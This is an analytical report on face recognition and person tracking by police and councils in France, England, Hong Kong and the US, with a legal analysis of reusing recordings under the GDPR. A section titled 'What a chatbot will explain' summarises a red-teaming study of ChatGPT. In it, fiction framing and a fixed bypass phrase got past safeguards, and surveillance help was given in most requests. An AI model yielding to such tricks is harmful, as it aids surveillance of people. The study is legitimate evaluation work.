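| Duthe and colleagues | Officers' statements and about thirty interviews | Searches that officers had forgotten or kept quiet about |
| CNIL | The ministry's written answers, then visits in May 2024 | Anything on computers from which the gendarmerie had already removed BriefCam |
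| CNPP | Log, database and files of one local authority | Searches before December 2022, and any tampering with the database |

The gendarmerie had a defensible reason to uninstall software whose legal status was in doubt, and nothing suggests that it meant to destroy evidence, but it could have copied the disks first. In Normandy, the authority's hard drives went to a court officer before anyone could reuse them.

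### Forbidding, disabling and removing

The ministry relied on a ban sent by email more than four years after the face search function arrived. The email reached the police but not the gendarmerie, whose criminal intelligence service reported the one known search a few months later. The investigators who ran that search had apparently never received the email. Officers who did receive it still had the button on their screens, and nobody was monitoring whether they clicked on it.

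Disabling the function removes its button, but an administrator can restore it, and Duthe and colleagues note that most of the police's BriefCam users were also administrators. The CNIL seems to have foreseen this. It suggested a lock controlled by an administrator account and an automatic alert to the ministry if anyone switched the function back on. The alert may be hard to deliver because BriefCam runs on dedicated computers with no internet connection, which the ministry presents as a safeguard. Someone would have to provide an internal link or collect the logs by hand.

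The CNIL preferred a version without face recognition. In December 2023 the publisher announced a licence that leaves the function out of the interface and the algorithms, and Canon stopped selling the function in France in January 2024, but this didn't change the copies already installed. In November 2024, a year after Disclose's article, the CNIL noted that some of the ministry's services still had software with functions resembling biometric processing, which officers could in theory use.

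In June 2025, the ministry told the left-wing MP Aurélien Saintoul that the publisher had promised to block the face module in the French version (*Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*). If the code is still there behind a block, this is closer to disabling the module than removing it, though officers could no longer turn it back on themselves.

An update can also restore face recognition after its removal. The inspectors recommended legal and technical reviews before the police acquire new digital tools. A review in 2015 would have found no face recognition in BriefCam, because the function came in a later update. The ministry would have to repeat the review for every new version, and the contract could require the publisher to announce new functions and deliver them switched off.

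Uninstalling the whole program, as the gendarmerie did, is the most reliable control but also the most disruptive. The gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service had to turn down three or four units that wanted help with footage. Duthe and colleagues found the suspension hard to understand and urged both forces to keep using BriefCam without face recognition until a replacement was ready. By June 2025 the police were using it again in a few services, but the gendarmerie had not reinstalled it.

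The replacement, Système V, is the state's own program and has neither face nor number plate recognition, though that could change. Duthe and colleagues argued that the European Union's AI Act, which a later section covers, could justify adding face recognition to investigative software under strict controls. They wrote that the ministry was already working towards this in French law.

### Live analysis until 2030

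French law treats live video analysis separately from searches of stored footage. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed the experimental use of software to analyse live camera feeds and flag predefined events to the police. It barred this software from using biometric data or face recognition. According to the CNIL, analysing live images of public places outside this experiment is forbidden in principle, except for statistics.

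The regulator also checked eight municipalities and found no face recognition in any of them. It did find some using software to spot parking offences or gatherings, which is in principle illegal, and it sent formal notices to six. (English councils, covered in the next section, work under different rules.)

The experiment was due to end in March 2025. Parliament extended it to 2027, then to 2030 through a security law known as RIPOST, adopted in July 2026. According to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026), Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez welcomed the law as a choice to be uncompromising with crime.

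The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net has opposed the experiment from the start. Its *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the software used to be limited to events such as matches and concerts. The police can now also use it around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, and can renew the permission for as long as the threat lasts. The group expects this to become almost permanent, since the authorities had already found a sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts. It adds that the experiment's evaluation committee criticised the software's effectiveness.

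Parliament has now extended a temporary measure twice, which supports La Quadrature's description of a strategy of small steps. The 2023 restriction on face recognition keeps the experiment well short of what BriefCam could do, but Parliament could gradually relax that too through further extensions.

### Searching the criminal records database

French police mainly use face recognition on footage to identify people. Investigators can compare a face from a video with several million photographs of named people in the *traitement des antécédents judiciaires* (TAJ), a national database of past criminal cases. This has never depended on BriefCam, whose face function started from a photograph and looked for that person in the footage.

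A government decree authorises the TAJ searches. The inspectors cite an April 2022 Conseil d'État ruling, in a case named after La Quadrature du Net, to support the view that these searches meet the test of absolute necessity. La Quadrature still considers the legal basis very doubtful. In *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), it points out that the database can include people who passed through a police station and were never prosecuted. Citing Disclose, it says that the police used TAJ face recognition up to a million times in 2024. By comparison, the dispute over whether officers searched by face in BriefCam once or fifty times concerns a small part of police face recognition.

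The issue became urgent in October 2026, after protests that began with school pupils and spread to people angry about the cost of living. LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026) reports violence and looting on the fringes of the demonstrations of 17 October. Gérald Darmanin, who was interior minister when the BriefCam story broke and is now justice minister, announced that the authorities would use face recognition to identify participants, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026). The police can draw on street cameras, shop cameras, drones and thousands of videos that the protesters posted themselves. Someone who films a march for friends may therefore be giving the police pictures of everyone around them.

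Investigators can combine the permitted tools to do much of what the forbidden function did. Once a TAJ search has identified a protester, an investigator with a magistrate's authorisation can use BriefCam to search the rest of the footage for the same jacket.

Officers on patrol also use face recognition. In La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), the Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux describes NEO as a face recognition tool on the work phones of all police officers and gendarmes. Her investigation opens with Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police stopped in Marseille in April 2025 and photographed without asking for his papers. He says they left him alone once they saw that he had legal residence. Lavrilleux considers this use illegal.

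The ministry justifies video analysis by the volume of footage and by the safeguards on its use. Investigators work only on recordings obtained for a criminal case, they make every decision themselves, and the software connects to no other database. These are serious arguments, and the T-shirt case shows what an investigation can gain. But the lack of a database connection gives limited protection, since the investigators in 2023 copied photographs from the TAJ into BriefCam.

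La Quadrature demands a complete ban on face recognition rather than better safeguards. It argues that the technology turns the face into a permanent identifier that the state can read without the person knowing, which amounts to a constant identity check. It places face recognition in a line of French police methods that includes Alphonse Bertillon's system of body measurements from 1883 and the identity booklets that France imposed on travelling people from 1912. This history doesn't prove that every face search is unjust, and a ban would also end searches for dangerous suspects. But a narrower rule depends on someone being able to check whether the police follow it, and neither the inspectors nor the CNIL could do so for most of the years in which officers had BriefCam's face search.

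## Street cameras that gained person tracking after they were installed

Street cameras can gain person tracking as quietly as French police gained BriefCam's face search, because a camera looks the same whatever software processes its footage. The operator may switch on a function the camera already has, or an outside company may offer to run its own software on the footage. Some programs follow people by their clothes, a method that rules about face recognition may not cover. AI chatbots now help people without specialist training plan or write such software.

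### Preston and North Tyneside

Two councils in the north of England compare the faces of passers-by in real time, North Tyneside on 193 cameras and Preston on 130. Liberty Investigates obtained these figures through freedom of information requests for *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). Councils increasingly buy cameras with built-in functions for recognising faces and detecting weapons, trespass or "aggressive behaviour", and choose which ones to switch on. Some councils own such cameras but have not used the face function. They could start years later by changing a setting, without any work in the street that residents would notice.

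It can be hard to find out which councils use the function. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they were using face recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they weren't. They may have stopped, or the staff who answered the first time may not have known which functions were on.

Preston says it uses the technology to deter and detect crime, anti-social behaviour, violence and aggression. When North Tyneside announced its cameras in March 2026, it said they would help investigate anti-social behaviour "and other offences". A council document that Liberty Investigates obtained also includes searching for vulnerable people and tracking "suspicious persons and activity", which doesn't require anyone to have committed an offence. Many of the cameras are in housing blocks. A tenant who goes out once a day passes the camera at the entrance about 730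 times a year, so the system could build a much fuller record of that tenant than of someone who visits the town centre on Saturdays.

North Tyneside Council runs watchlists on all 193 of its cameras and adds people to them at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston says it has only one watchlist, which is on an indoor camera and lists people banned from the town hall. That camera is in the council's One Stop Shop, so everyone who comes in for help with welfare or benefits has their face compared with the list.

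Preston's street cameras have the face function enabled but no watchlist, so they can't raise an alert about a particular person. The function may still let staff search stored footage by face. Lancashire Police officers can also watch the live feeds during an investigation.

Neither council consulted the public about face recognition. North Tyneside Council's April 2026 update for residents, *Council Updates and Current Consultations* (2026), lists "AI-powered CCTV" under "You Said, We Did" as its response to requests for better community safety. But residents who asked for safer streets did not necessarily ask for software that recognises them. Helen Bell, a Green Party councillor in the borough, thinks residents might be surprised to learn that the cameras are in their town centres. A committee of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, has proposed guidance encouraging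 members to consult communities first. Harlow has announced a similar network, and Hammersmith and Fulham plans live face recognition at ten busy places.

### Rules written for vans and ordinary CCTV

British police mostly use live face recognition in short deployments, often from a van. Under the rules that North Yorkshire Police (2026) describes, the system immediately deletes any face that matches nobody on the watchlist, and officers delete the watchlist when the deployment ends. A camera fixed to a block of flats is deployed indefinitely, so a person could stay on its watchlist until somebody remembers to remove them. Councils would need to make each entry expire, perhaps after 30 days, so that the police would have to ask again to keep it.

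Fylde Council, for example, usually deletes recordings after 31 days but keeps them longer if they may show a crime or other incident, according to its *Public space surveillance cameras privacy notice*. If the system recognises faces, the software may also store face templates, alerts and a list of the times when it found someone, and these need their own deletion dates.

On the legal basis, Wyre Council, another Lancashire authority, relies on Article 6(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers tasks in the public interest, and on two crime statutes from 1994 and 1998. For sensitive data its notice cites Article 9(2). That provision lists ten alternative conditions, so a council that matched faces would have to say which one it met. Parliament also passed both crime statutes long before face recognition worked on street footage. They are good authority for running cameras,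 but much weaker authority for comparing every passer-by with a list. (The next section takes up the legal test for new uses of recordings.)

English and Welsh councils must also pay "due regard" to a Surveillance Camera Code. According to the government's *Surveillance camera code of practice a guide for local authorities*, the code covers every camera system a council uses, including drones and cameras on vehicles. *Guidance for Local Authorities*, published in August 2026, includes face recognition among these systems. The code therefore applies in North Tyneside, but a council can pay due regard to a rule and still depart from it for a good reason. The commissioner responsible for the code encourages, reviews and advises, and nobody outside the council has to approve the switch.

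Carmarthenshire County Council's *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026) does not currently permit face recognition or AI analysis in the Welsh council's camera systems. Anyone who wants to introduce either must first complete a data protection impact assessment and an ethical review, then get formal approval from the senior officer responsible for information risk. A council can adopt or repeal such a rule without waiting for Parliament.

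### Hong Kong's camera network

Hong Kong's police switched on face recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026). They had been installing the cameras since 2024. In July 2025, while the force was still choosing sites, an officer said in RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025) that the function could be activated once the back end was ready. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports that the network has more than 10,000 cameras and that about 60,000 are planned by 2028. About 6,000 of the 11,000 cameras in use at the end of 2025 came from other government departments, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). The force also takes feeds from the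 railway operator and plans to connect shopping malls. Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page lists national security first among the system's four purposes, ahead of preventing crime.

An officer of at least inspector rank must authorise the use of face recognition, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). The police told the state-run Global Times that only a small number of trained officers have access and that the force logs and reviews every operation. They also promise to keep footage for no more than 31 days and face recognition data for no more than 180 (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). If they keep a face record for five months after deleting the footage it came from, an officer who doubts a match, or a defence lawyer who disputes it, may have no video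 to check. A year before the rollout, Eric Lai of the Georgetown Center for Asian Law told AFP that no independent watchdog effectively oversees the city's police and that no clear rules govern their use of AI (Jamaica Observer, 2025).

### Why Flock's promise doesn't bind the police

Flock Safety, an American company, makes roadside cameras that read number plates. It has 120,000 of them, in every US state except Alaska, according to *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), an article from the CNIL's innovation laboratory. About 7,000 police departments, roughly 40% of the country's total, have contracts with the company. The software also recognises a car's colour, make and model, and details such as a bumper sticker or a dent. It keeps the data for 30 days, and police in one town can search cameras across the country.

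Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, has promised that "we will not add facial recognition to our devices". But *Surveillance Finds a Way* (Koebler, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reports that another company, VIDIZMO, advertises that it can export footage from Flock's system to its own platform, which recognises faces. In May a VIDIZMO salesperson emailed the deputy police chief of Johnson City, Tennessee, offering face recognition on data from Flock and from Axon, which makes police body cameras, in "one searchable platform". The email is not evidence that Johnson City or any other department has bought the service.

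Langley could keep this promise even if police searched Flock's pictures by face, because the promise covers Flock's devices and VIDIZMO's software runs elsewhere. Once a department exports a video file, any program that reads ordinary video can process it, and Flock is not a party to the department's contract with the second company. The 30-day limit has the same weakness, because exported copies follow the department's own retention rules.

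Flock could back up its promise by forbidding face matching in its customer contracts and cutting off departments that break the rule, or by limiting bulk exports. It couldn't block exports altogether, since police need to hand evidence to prosecutors. Langley or a later owner could also drop the policy. The main thing that holds a company to such a promise is the business it would lose by breaking it, which can be considerable. The doorbell camera company Ring ended its partnership with Flock in February 2026 after a Super Bowl advertisement raised fears of face recognition. But VIDIZMO didn't make the promise and loses nothing when Flock's customers feel betrayed. As Koebler points out, when one company rules something out, another can profit by selling it.

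A camera aimed at number plates will often record no face, or one too small to compare, so VIDIZMO's offer is probably more useful for body cameras, which film people from a few feet away. Combining plates with faces could still be powerful, because a plate can be traced to the car's registered owner and a face could show who was driving.

A law that forbids the police to search by face would cover both companies' products, because it binds the department that holds the footage. It would apply regardless of which supplier the department chose or what that supplier's chief executive had said.

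### What access logs catch

Flock logs who ran each search, when, and the reason they typed in. The best-known misuse cases show what these logs can reveal. In 2023, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used Flock 228 times over about four months to look up the cars of a former girlfriend and her new partner, entering false reasons. The log later gave investigators a record of each search. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman and typed as the reason "had an abortion, search for female". Reporters at 404 Media learned of this search because searches by outside agencies also appear in the logs of the departments whose cameras they cover. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety, but records released later described the case as a death investigation.

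These logs provided evidence that French investigators lacked in the BriefCam affair. Discipline can also follow. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news, reports that the University at Buffalo paused a trial of Flock cameras after police employees were suspended. It also mentions three officers charged or indicted for allegedly misusing number plate readers, though not necessarily Flock's. According to the same issue, at least ten local governments have moved to restrict or drop Flock.

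But at least 200 searches went ahead in Sedgwick despite the log. A log deters people only if somebody reads it, and the only reason it shows for a search is the one the searcher chose to give. It is also awkward for a subordinate to report a police chief.

Random checks would help against persistent misuse. If an auditor examined 1% of all searches, the chance of picking at least one of the chief's 228 would be 1 − 0.99^228, or about 90%, though the auditor would still have to recognize that the stated reason was false. Having software count how often each user looks up the same plate, and questioning anyone who does so dozens of times without a case number, would be more effective. Neither method does much against an officer who looks up an ex-partner once. A 1% check would miss that search 99% of the time, and one search may be enough to learn where someone now lives.

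Flock's log doesn't cover searches run on exported footage in other software. It might show that an officer downloaded a file, but not that the officer then ran fifty faces through another company's software. Any record of those searches would be in the second company's log, if it keeps one. When North Yorkshire Police planned to introduce live face recognition, Jo Coles, the deputy mayor responsible for policing, asked for assurances about whether the companies supplying the technology would have any access to the area's data (York and North Yorkshire Combined Authority, *North Yorkshire Police exploring the roll out of live facial recognition*).

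People whose movements officers look up usually can't inspect the log. A woman whose former partner works for the police might learn about the searches only if a reporter, an auditor or a prosecutor finds them. Departments could reduce this problem by publishing their logs without the plate numbers and by telling people when a search of their movements had no proper purpose.

### Following people without their faces

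Veritone, an American software company, sells a tool called Track that finds the same person in different videos by body, clothing and accessories, without comparing faces. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 that Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that Veritone's chief executive described it as a way to help police where they aren't allowed to track people by their faces.

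Several American cities and states restrict police use of face recognition. These rules usually define the technology as software that identifies people from their facial features, which excludes a program that searches for a red coat and a grey rucksack. Rules on biometric data may not cover such a program either. French inspectors, for example, did not count BriefCam's clothing search as biometric.

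Defenders of appearance search reasonably argue that, because people change their clothes, the software mostly connects movements within one day and produces no permanent identifier that a thief could steal. They add that it is closer to what officers have always done when they ask a shopkeeper about a man in a green hat.

A record of someone's movements over a day can include a visit to a clinic, a mosque, a lawyer's office or a demonstration, and identifying them once, at a ticket barrier or from a number plate, links their name to the whole record. Searching by clothing is also likely to pick out the wrong people when many dress alike, as the Hamburg study of tracking software found. A description such as "dark jacket, jeans, white trainers" might fit hundreds of people in a town centre on a Saturday.

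North Tyneside Council says that Northumbria Police can now request footage without knowing the date or time, because the system can find it from a description of a suspect or vehicle. Previously, an officer had to know roughly when something happened before requesting a recording, which kept most requests tied to an incident. The description search could continue unchanged if the council switched off face recognition.

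The cameras can also send alerts about unusual activity, such as a large group gathering. These alerts are about a crowd, but they can lead an operator to track one person in it. For example, an operator alerted to a group of teenagers outside a shop can follow one of them home by their clothes.

A rule could close the gap by describing what the software does instead of the part of the body it uses. It might cover any software that links sightings of the same person across cameras or days, whether by face, gait, clothing or a future method. It would need an exception for brief tracking within one camera's view, because counting software has to follow people for a few seconds to avoid counting them twice.

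### What a chatbot will explain

A council or police force that wants person tracking normally buys it from a specialist company, whose licences, prices and promises place loose limits on tracking. General AI models weaken those limits by helping people do some of the work themselves.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how readily OpenAI's chatbot helps with surveillance by submitting 110 requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. The test used the default model that a first-time user gets without logging in. Half of the requests were in plain language, and the other half used known tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction. A person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

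| Type of request | Requests | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 55 | 33 | 60% |
| Using tricks to get past safeguards | 55 | 40 | 73% |
| All | 110 | 73 | 66% |

The plain requests matter most because an ordinary employee could have typed them without knowing any way around the safeguards. Hussain repeated the 22 plain requests that had failed, adding a fixed phrase designed to get past the safeguards, and eight of them succeeded. Some answers contained a refusal but then supplied part of what the user had asked for.

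These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain wrote the requests to explore what the chatbot could produce and adjusted them after a pilot, and many of them had nothing to do with cameras. Each ran only once, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model answered. A detailed answer also isn't a working system, since someone still has to get the footage, run the software and correct its errors. Some requests described tasks with lawful uses, such as planning a camera network, and a chatbot that refused all of them would turn away security engineers and researchers.

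Vision-language models, another kind of general model, can analyze the footage itself and answer questions about it in ordinary words. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly small ones on 950 surveillance videos of crimes and accidents, about 34 hours in all. Their program took one frame per second and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed a fight. The most reliable model flagged possibly relevant activity in more than 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%, which would leave a person about five hours to watch.

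The same result means the model may have flagged nothing in up to a third of the videos, even though each came from a crime or accident category. Cavasin and colleagues present the system as a first sift, with an officer checking whatever it flags. It looks for events, not individuals, so it isn't person tracking, but it is relevant here because the user describes the target in a sentence and doesn't have to train a program for each kind of event. An officer who can ask about a fight can also ask about a woman in a yellow headscarf, though the study didn't test how well the models handle such requests.

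These tools make access to footage the most important thing to control. A company can refuse to sell face recognition, and OpenAI can make ChatGPT refuse more requests, but anyone with exported video can look for another tool. The table compares how much four kinds of rules would cover in practice.

| Rule | Camera's own face function | Other software on exported footage | Search by clothing or description |
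|---|---|---|---|
| Flock's promise | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Law against police searching by face | Covered | Covered | Usually not covered |
| Carmarthenshire's policy | Needs approval | Doesn't bind police who hold a copy | Needs approval if it uses AI |
| Surveillance Camera Code | Council must consider the code | Weak once a copy leaves the council | Council must consider the code |

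A council could fill the gap in the third column by attaching conditions to every recording it gives the police. The police would agree to use the file only for the named case, run no face or appearance search without permission, and delete it on a set date. This would work better if the council logged the files it hands over than if it logged only searches.

### Crimes solved and people wrongly accused

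The Hong Kong police credit SmartView with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases and make more than 2,800 arrests since 2024. But the force had only just switched on face recognition when Noovo Info published these figures, so they are evidence for ordinary cameras and the officers who watch them. The figures also don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved anyway, or whether crime fell faster in streets with cameras than in streets without them. A fair test of face recognition would compare similar cases in the months before and after 16 November.

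The police mainly expect the technology to make reviewing footage easier and to help find missing people, especially those with dementia. Senior Superintendent Leung Ming-leung told The Standard that reviewing footage takes a huge amount of staff time and that the technology adds "thousands of eyes" working around the clock. Finding missing people may be the best reason for searching many cameras at once, because the family usually supplies the photograph, the person may be in danger within hours, and a wrong match does little harm if officers only ask whether someone needs help.

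Britain's policing minister, Sarah Jones, calls police face recognition the "biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching". Both can connect a stranger with a crime, but DNA matching uses a sample from the crime scene, while live face recognition checks everybody who walks past a camera.

As in the classroom example, wrong matches increase with the number of comparisons, and street cameras make far more comparisons than a school does. If each of North Tyneside's 193 cameras recorded 1,000 usable faces a day and compared them with a watchlist of 100 people, the system would make 19.3 million comparisons a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, it would raise about 19 false alerts a day. The number of correct alerts would depend on how many wanted people walked past. Fewer people might pass the cameras, or the list might be shorter, and errors would not be independent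 when the same person passed several cameras.

Searching stored footage raises the same problem. If Hong Kong's 10,000 cameras each recorded 1,000 faces a day, 31 days of footage would contain 310 million faces, and a search for one suspect at the same error rate would return about 310 false matches. With 60,000 cameras it would return about 1,860. Limiting the search to one district and one afternoon would remove most of these errors and protect most uninvolved people. An inspector who authorises a search could require this limit.

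Hong Kong's police answer that a person will review everything the software flags and that officers will use other investigative methods before acting. Police forces elsewhere have broken the same promise. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, cites a Washington Post investigation. It found that officers who were supposed to treat a match as a lead often arrested the software's top match without investigating first. Guariglia concludes that police should not have the technology at all, however accurate it becomes.

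Mistakes also happen outside policing. In August 2026, a Sainsbury's supermarket in London paused its use of face recognition after a man was wrongly accused of shoplifting. Such an error can come from the software or from staff who approach the wrong customer, but it makes little difference to the person accused. Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to reject the software's match.

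Northamptonshire Police answers such worries with the old argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to worry about, but the man in Sainsbury's had nothing to hide, and neither, presumably, did the woman in Kansas whose former boyfriend ran the police department. The force's comparison with the arguments over CCTV 30 years ago is more interesting, because many people who objected then did get used to the cameras. But those cameras recorded the street, and someone watched the tape if a crime happened. Accepting that can't be taken as agreeing to be recognised by the same cameras today.

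Sarah Lasoye of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, objects that councils introduced the technology without the knowledge or informed consent of the communities they serve. Getting consent from each person in a street is impractical, but communities could still decide through their elected councillors, if the councillors know that the function exists and have some figures to judge it by. North Tyneside could publish monthly figures showing how many alerts its cameras raised, how many named the wrong person, how many led to an arrest and how many people were on the watchlist.

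## When European law allows a recording to be used for a new purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most cases in which someone in the European Union lawfully holds a recording and wants to use it for a new purpose. It has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles information about identifiable people. A separate directive covers the police when they investigate crime, and parts of the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025.

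Suppose that, in the study of 40 pupils and 12 lessons, a university team filmed the lessons to measure how much time went on teaching, and the parents signed a form stating that purpose. Two years later, the team wants to add a face filter to learn which pupils became more talkative. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how it interprets the rules for research in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). It adopted this text in April for public consultation, so details may still change.

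### When video becomes biometric data

A recording of recognisable people is personal data, so the GDPR covered the lesson recordings from the start. Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly, as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A recital adds that photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that make this identification possible. The recordings were therefore ordinary personal data while the team was timing the teaching. The team starts to process biometric data when its software computes the first face template.

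Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless one of ten exceptions applies. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices discuss a shopping centre that stores templates to recognise returning visitors. They class this as biometric identification because the aim is to pick out particular people, even without their names. On that reading, Article 9 also covers the team's tracking of pupils it knows only as Group 17 and Group 9, and the "anonymous signatures" that Milestone describes. It does not cover software that only counts faces, and it probably doesn't cover a search by clothing.

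### Keeping the footage for two years

The team also has to show that it was entitled to keep the footage. The EDPB accepts that researchers may keep data to let others check their results, and may keep them longer for future projects if they name at least an area of research and the projects are reasonably foreseeable. A team that kept the lesson recordings for follow-up work on classroom participation could probably meet this standard, but it would already be in breach if it kept them only because it had neglected to delete them.

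### Why research skips the compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) contains the purpose limitation rule, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the people and the organisation
- the nature of the data, including whether they fall under Article 9
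- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes

A face filter would be hard to justify here. Measuring teaching time and following individual children are only loosely linked purposes, the children had little say in the filming, and the new data are biometric. A leaked face template could also be matched to photographs for years. Good safeguards would help, but they might not be enough.

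Researchers don't have to apply the compatibility test if they adopt the safeguards required by Article 89(1), because Article 5(1)(b) treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. The EDPB applies this presumption both to data from earlier research and to data collected for an unrelated reason.

The work has to be genuine research, for which the EDPB gives six indicators: a systematic method, adherence to the field's ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, an aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six counts as research unless there is evidence otherwise. If it misses some, the people running it have to justify calling it research. The university team would easily pass if it had a research plan, ethics approval and an intention to publish. A head teacher who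 wanted a ranking of quiet pupils would fail, like the retailer in one of the EDPB's examples, which analyses its customers to improve its marketing.

### Consent to filming and consent to face matching

A compatible purpose still needs a legal basis under Article 6, and the EDPB warns against confusing compatibility with legal basis. If the team relied on the parents' consent as its legal basis, that consent has to be specific. Consent to filming to measure teaching time does not cover computing a template of each child's face, so the EDPB expects researchers to obtain new consent or find another legal basis.

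The parents may, however, have consented only to participation in the study, which ethics rules often require. The EDPB distinguishes this from consent as a legal basis for using personal data. Public universities in many countries can instead rely on a task in the public interest, if national law gives them one, and that basis can often cover a new project too. Few parents would know which kind of consent they had signed. A team that tells parents their consent protects the children, then relies on a public-interest task when that consent doesn't cover a new use, would struggle to show that it meets the GDPR's fairness principle.

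Researchers can avoid some of this by asking for broad consent at the start. The EDPB allows people to agree to an area of research, such as cancer research, when researchers cannot yet describe the individual projects, but "scientific research" alone is too vague. Researchers have to make up for the missing detail, for instance by publishing information about each project or having an independent body review it. They also have to ask again if a project goes beyond what people would reasonably expect. A form covering "research on how pupils take part in lessons" might include the team's question about talkative pupils, though parents could still be surprised that the team would answer it by using software to recognise their child's face.

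Consent must also be freely given. The EDPB doubts that pupils can give it freely, because they are in a weaker position than whoever is asking, and it tells researchers not to rely on consent if there is any doubt. Sweden's data protection authority had already applied this reasoning in 2019, in the school attendance case mentioned earlier. It fined the municipality 200,000 kronor over a three-week trial with 22 pupils. It held that the families' consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school, and found that the school could have taken attendance in a less intrusive way.

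A university team with no power over marks is in a better position than that school. Still, regulators are suspicious of consent in this setting, although new consent is the obvious remedy for an old form that was too narrow.

### A separate exception for faces

The research presumption also covers biometric data, but the EDPB points out that researchers must also meet one of the exceptions in Article 9(2). The team has no earlier exception to reuse, because it didn't need one when it was only timing the teaching.

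One exception is explicit consent. Another, in Article 9(2)(j), covers research under an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects the people concerned. Denmark, Finland, Germany and several other countries have laws intended to provide this legal basis. Germany's federal law lets researchers use sensitive data without consent if this is necessary and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Member states can add stricter conditions for biometric data, so the same project might need new consent in one country and only ethics approval in another.

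The exception for data that people have manifestly made public doesn't cover the school's captioned team photograph, because the EDPB looks for a deliberate choice by the person concerned and does not count pictures that somebody else posted.

Consent is also harder to rely on when a recording shows many people. In the 2020 guidelines, the EDPB describes a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the system is unlawful unless every other guest it scans has consented too, because it must scan their faces to find the VIPs. By the same logic, consent from 39 of 40 pupils is not enough if the software also computes a template for the 40th, or for a parent at the door. The team would have to mask those people before running the filter, or rely on a research law.

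### Notice, safeguards and the impact assessment

Researchers have to inform people early enough for them to react before the new use begins. The EDPB says notice should be longer the more intrusive the project, the more sensitive the data and the more vulnerable the people, so reusing recordings of children's faces calls for long notice. It also warns that a team may break the law if it deliberately deletes contact details while expecting to reuse the data. If families have moved and the team can't find them, it can post information at the school or advertise locally.

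Under Article 89(1), researchers must use anonymous data if it would answer their question. Following a pupil from lesson to lesson requires some identifier, so the EDPB would expect coded labels instead of names. It also wants researchers to use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. A team that could link the pupils just as well with a seating plan would have trouble justifying a face filter. For biometric data, the EDPB suggests ethics approval, tight limits on what the data is used for, strict access controls, and secure systems where researchers work on the data without copying it.

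Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when a project is likely to create a high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs, and a project with two usually needs an assessment. The face filter has at least three, since it involves sensitive data, children and a fairly new technology. The assessment must describe the project, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them.

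The assessment should also include estimates of the software's errors, such as the 37% chance that it mistakes a pupil who refused for a classmate at least once. The team should also consider what would happen if someone combined the results with other records or passed them to the school. If a high risk remains after the safeguards, Article 36 requires the team to consult the data protection authority before starting. The Swedish school did not make an adequate assessment or consult the authority.

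### What the team may do

The team probably can't switch on the filter for the whole class based on the old form. After an impact assessment and advance notice, it can probably use the filter on pupils whose families give new, explicit consent, as long as the software doesn't process anyone else's face. Several facts would change this.

| Changed fact | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| National law permits biometric research with ethics approval | The team may not need new consent, but still needs notice and safeguards |
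| The original form described face matching across lessons | The old consent may suffice if it was explicit and freely given |
| A seating plan would link the pupils equally well | The filter is probably unnecessary, and therefore unlawful |
| The school will see each pupil's results | Part of the purpose is no longer research, so the compatibility test applies |
| Some families cannot be found | The team has to leave out and mask their children, or rely on a research law |

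### When the police ask for the lessons

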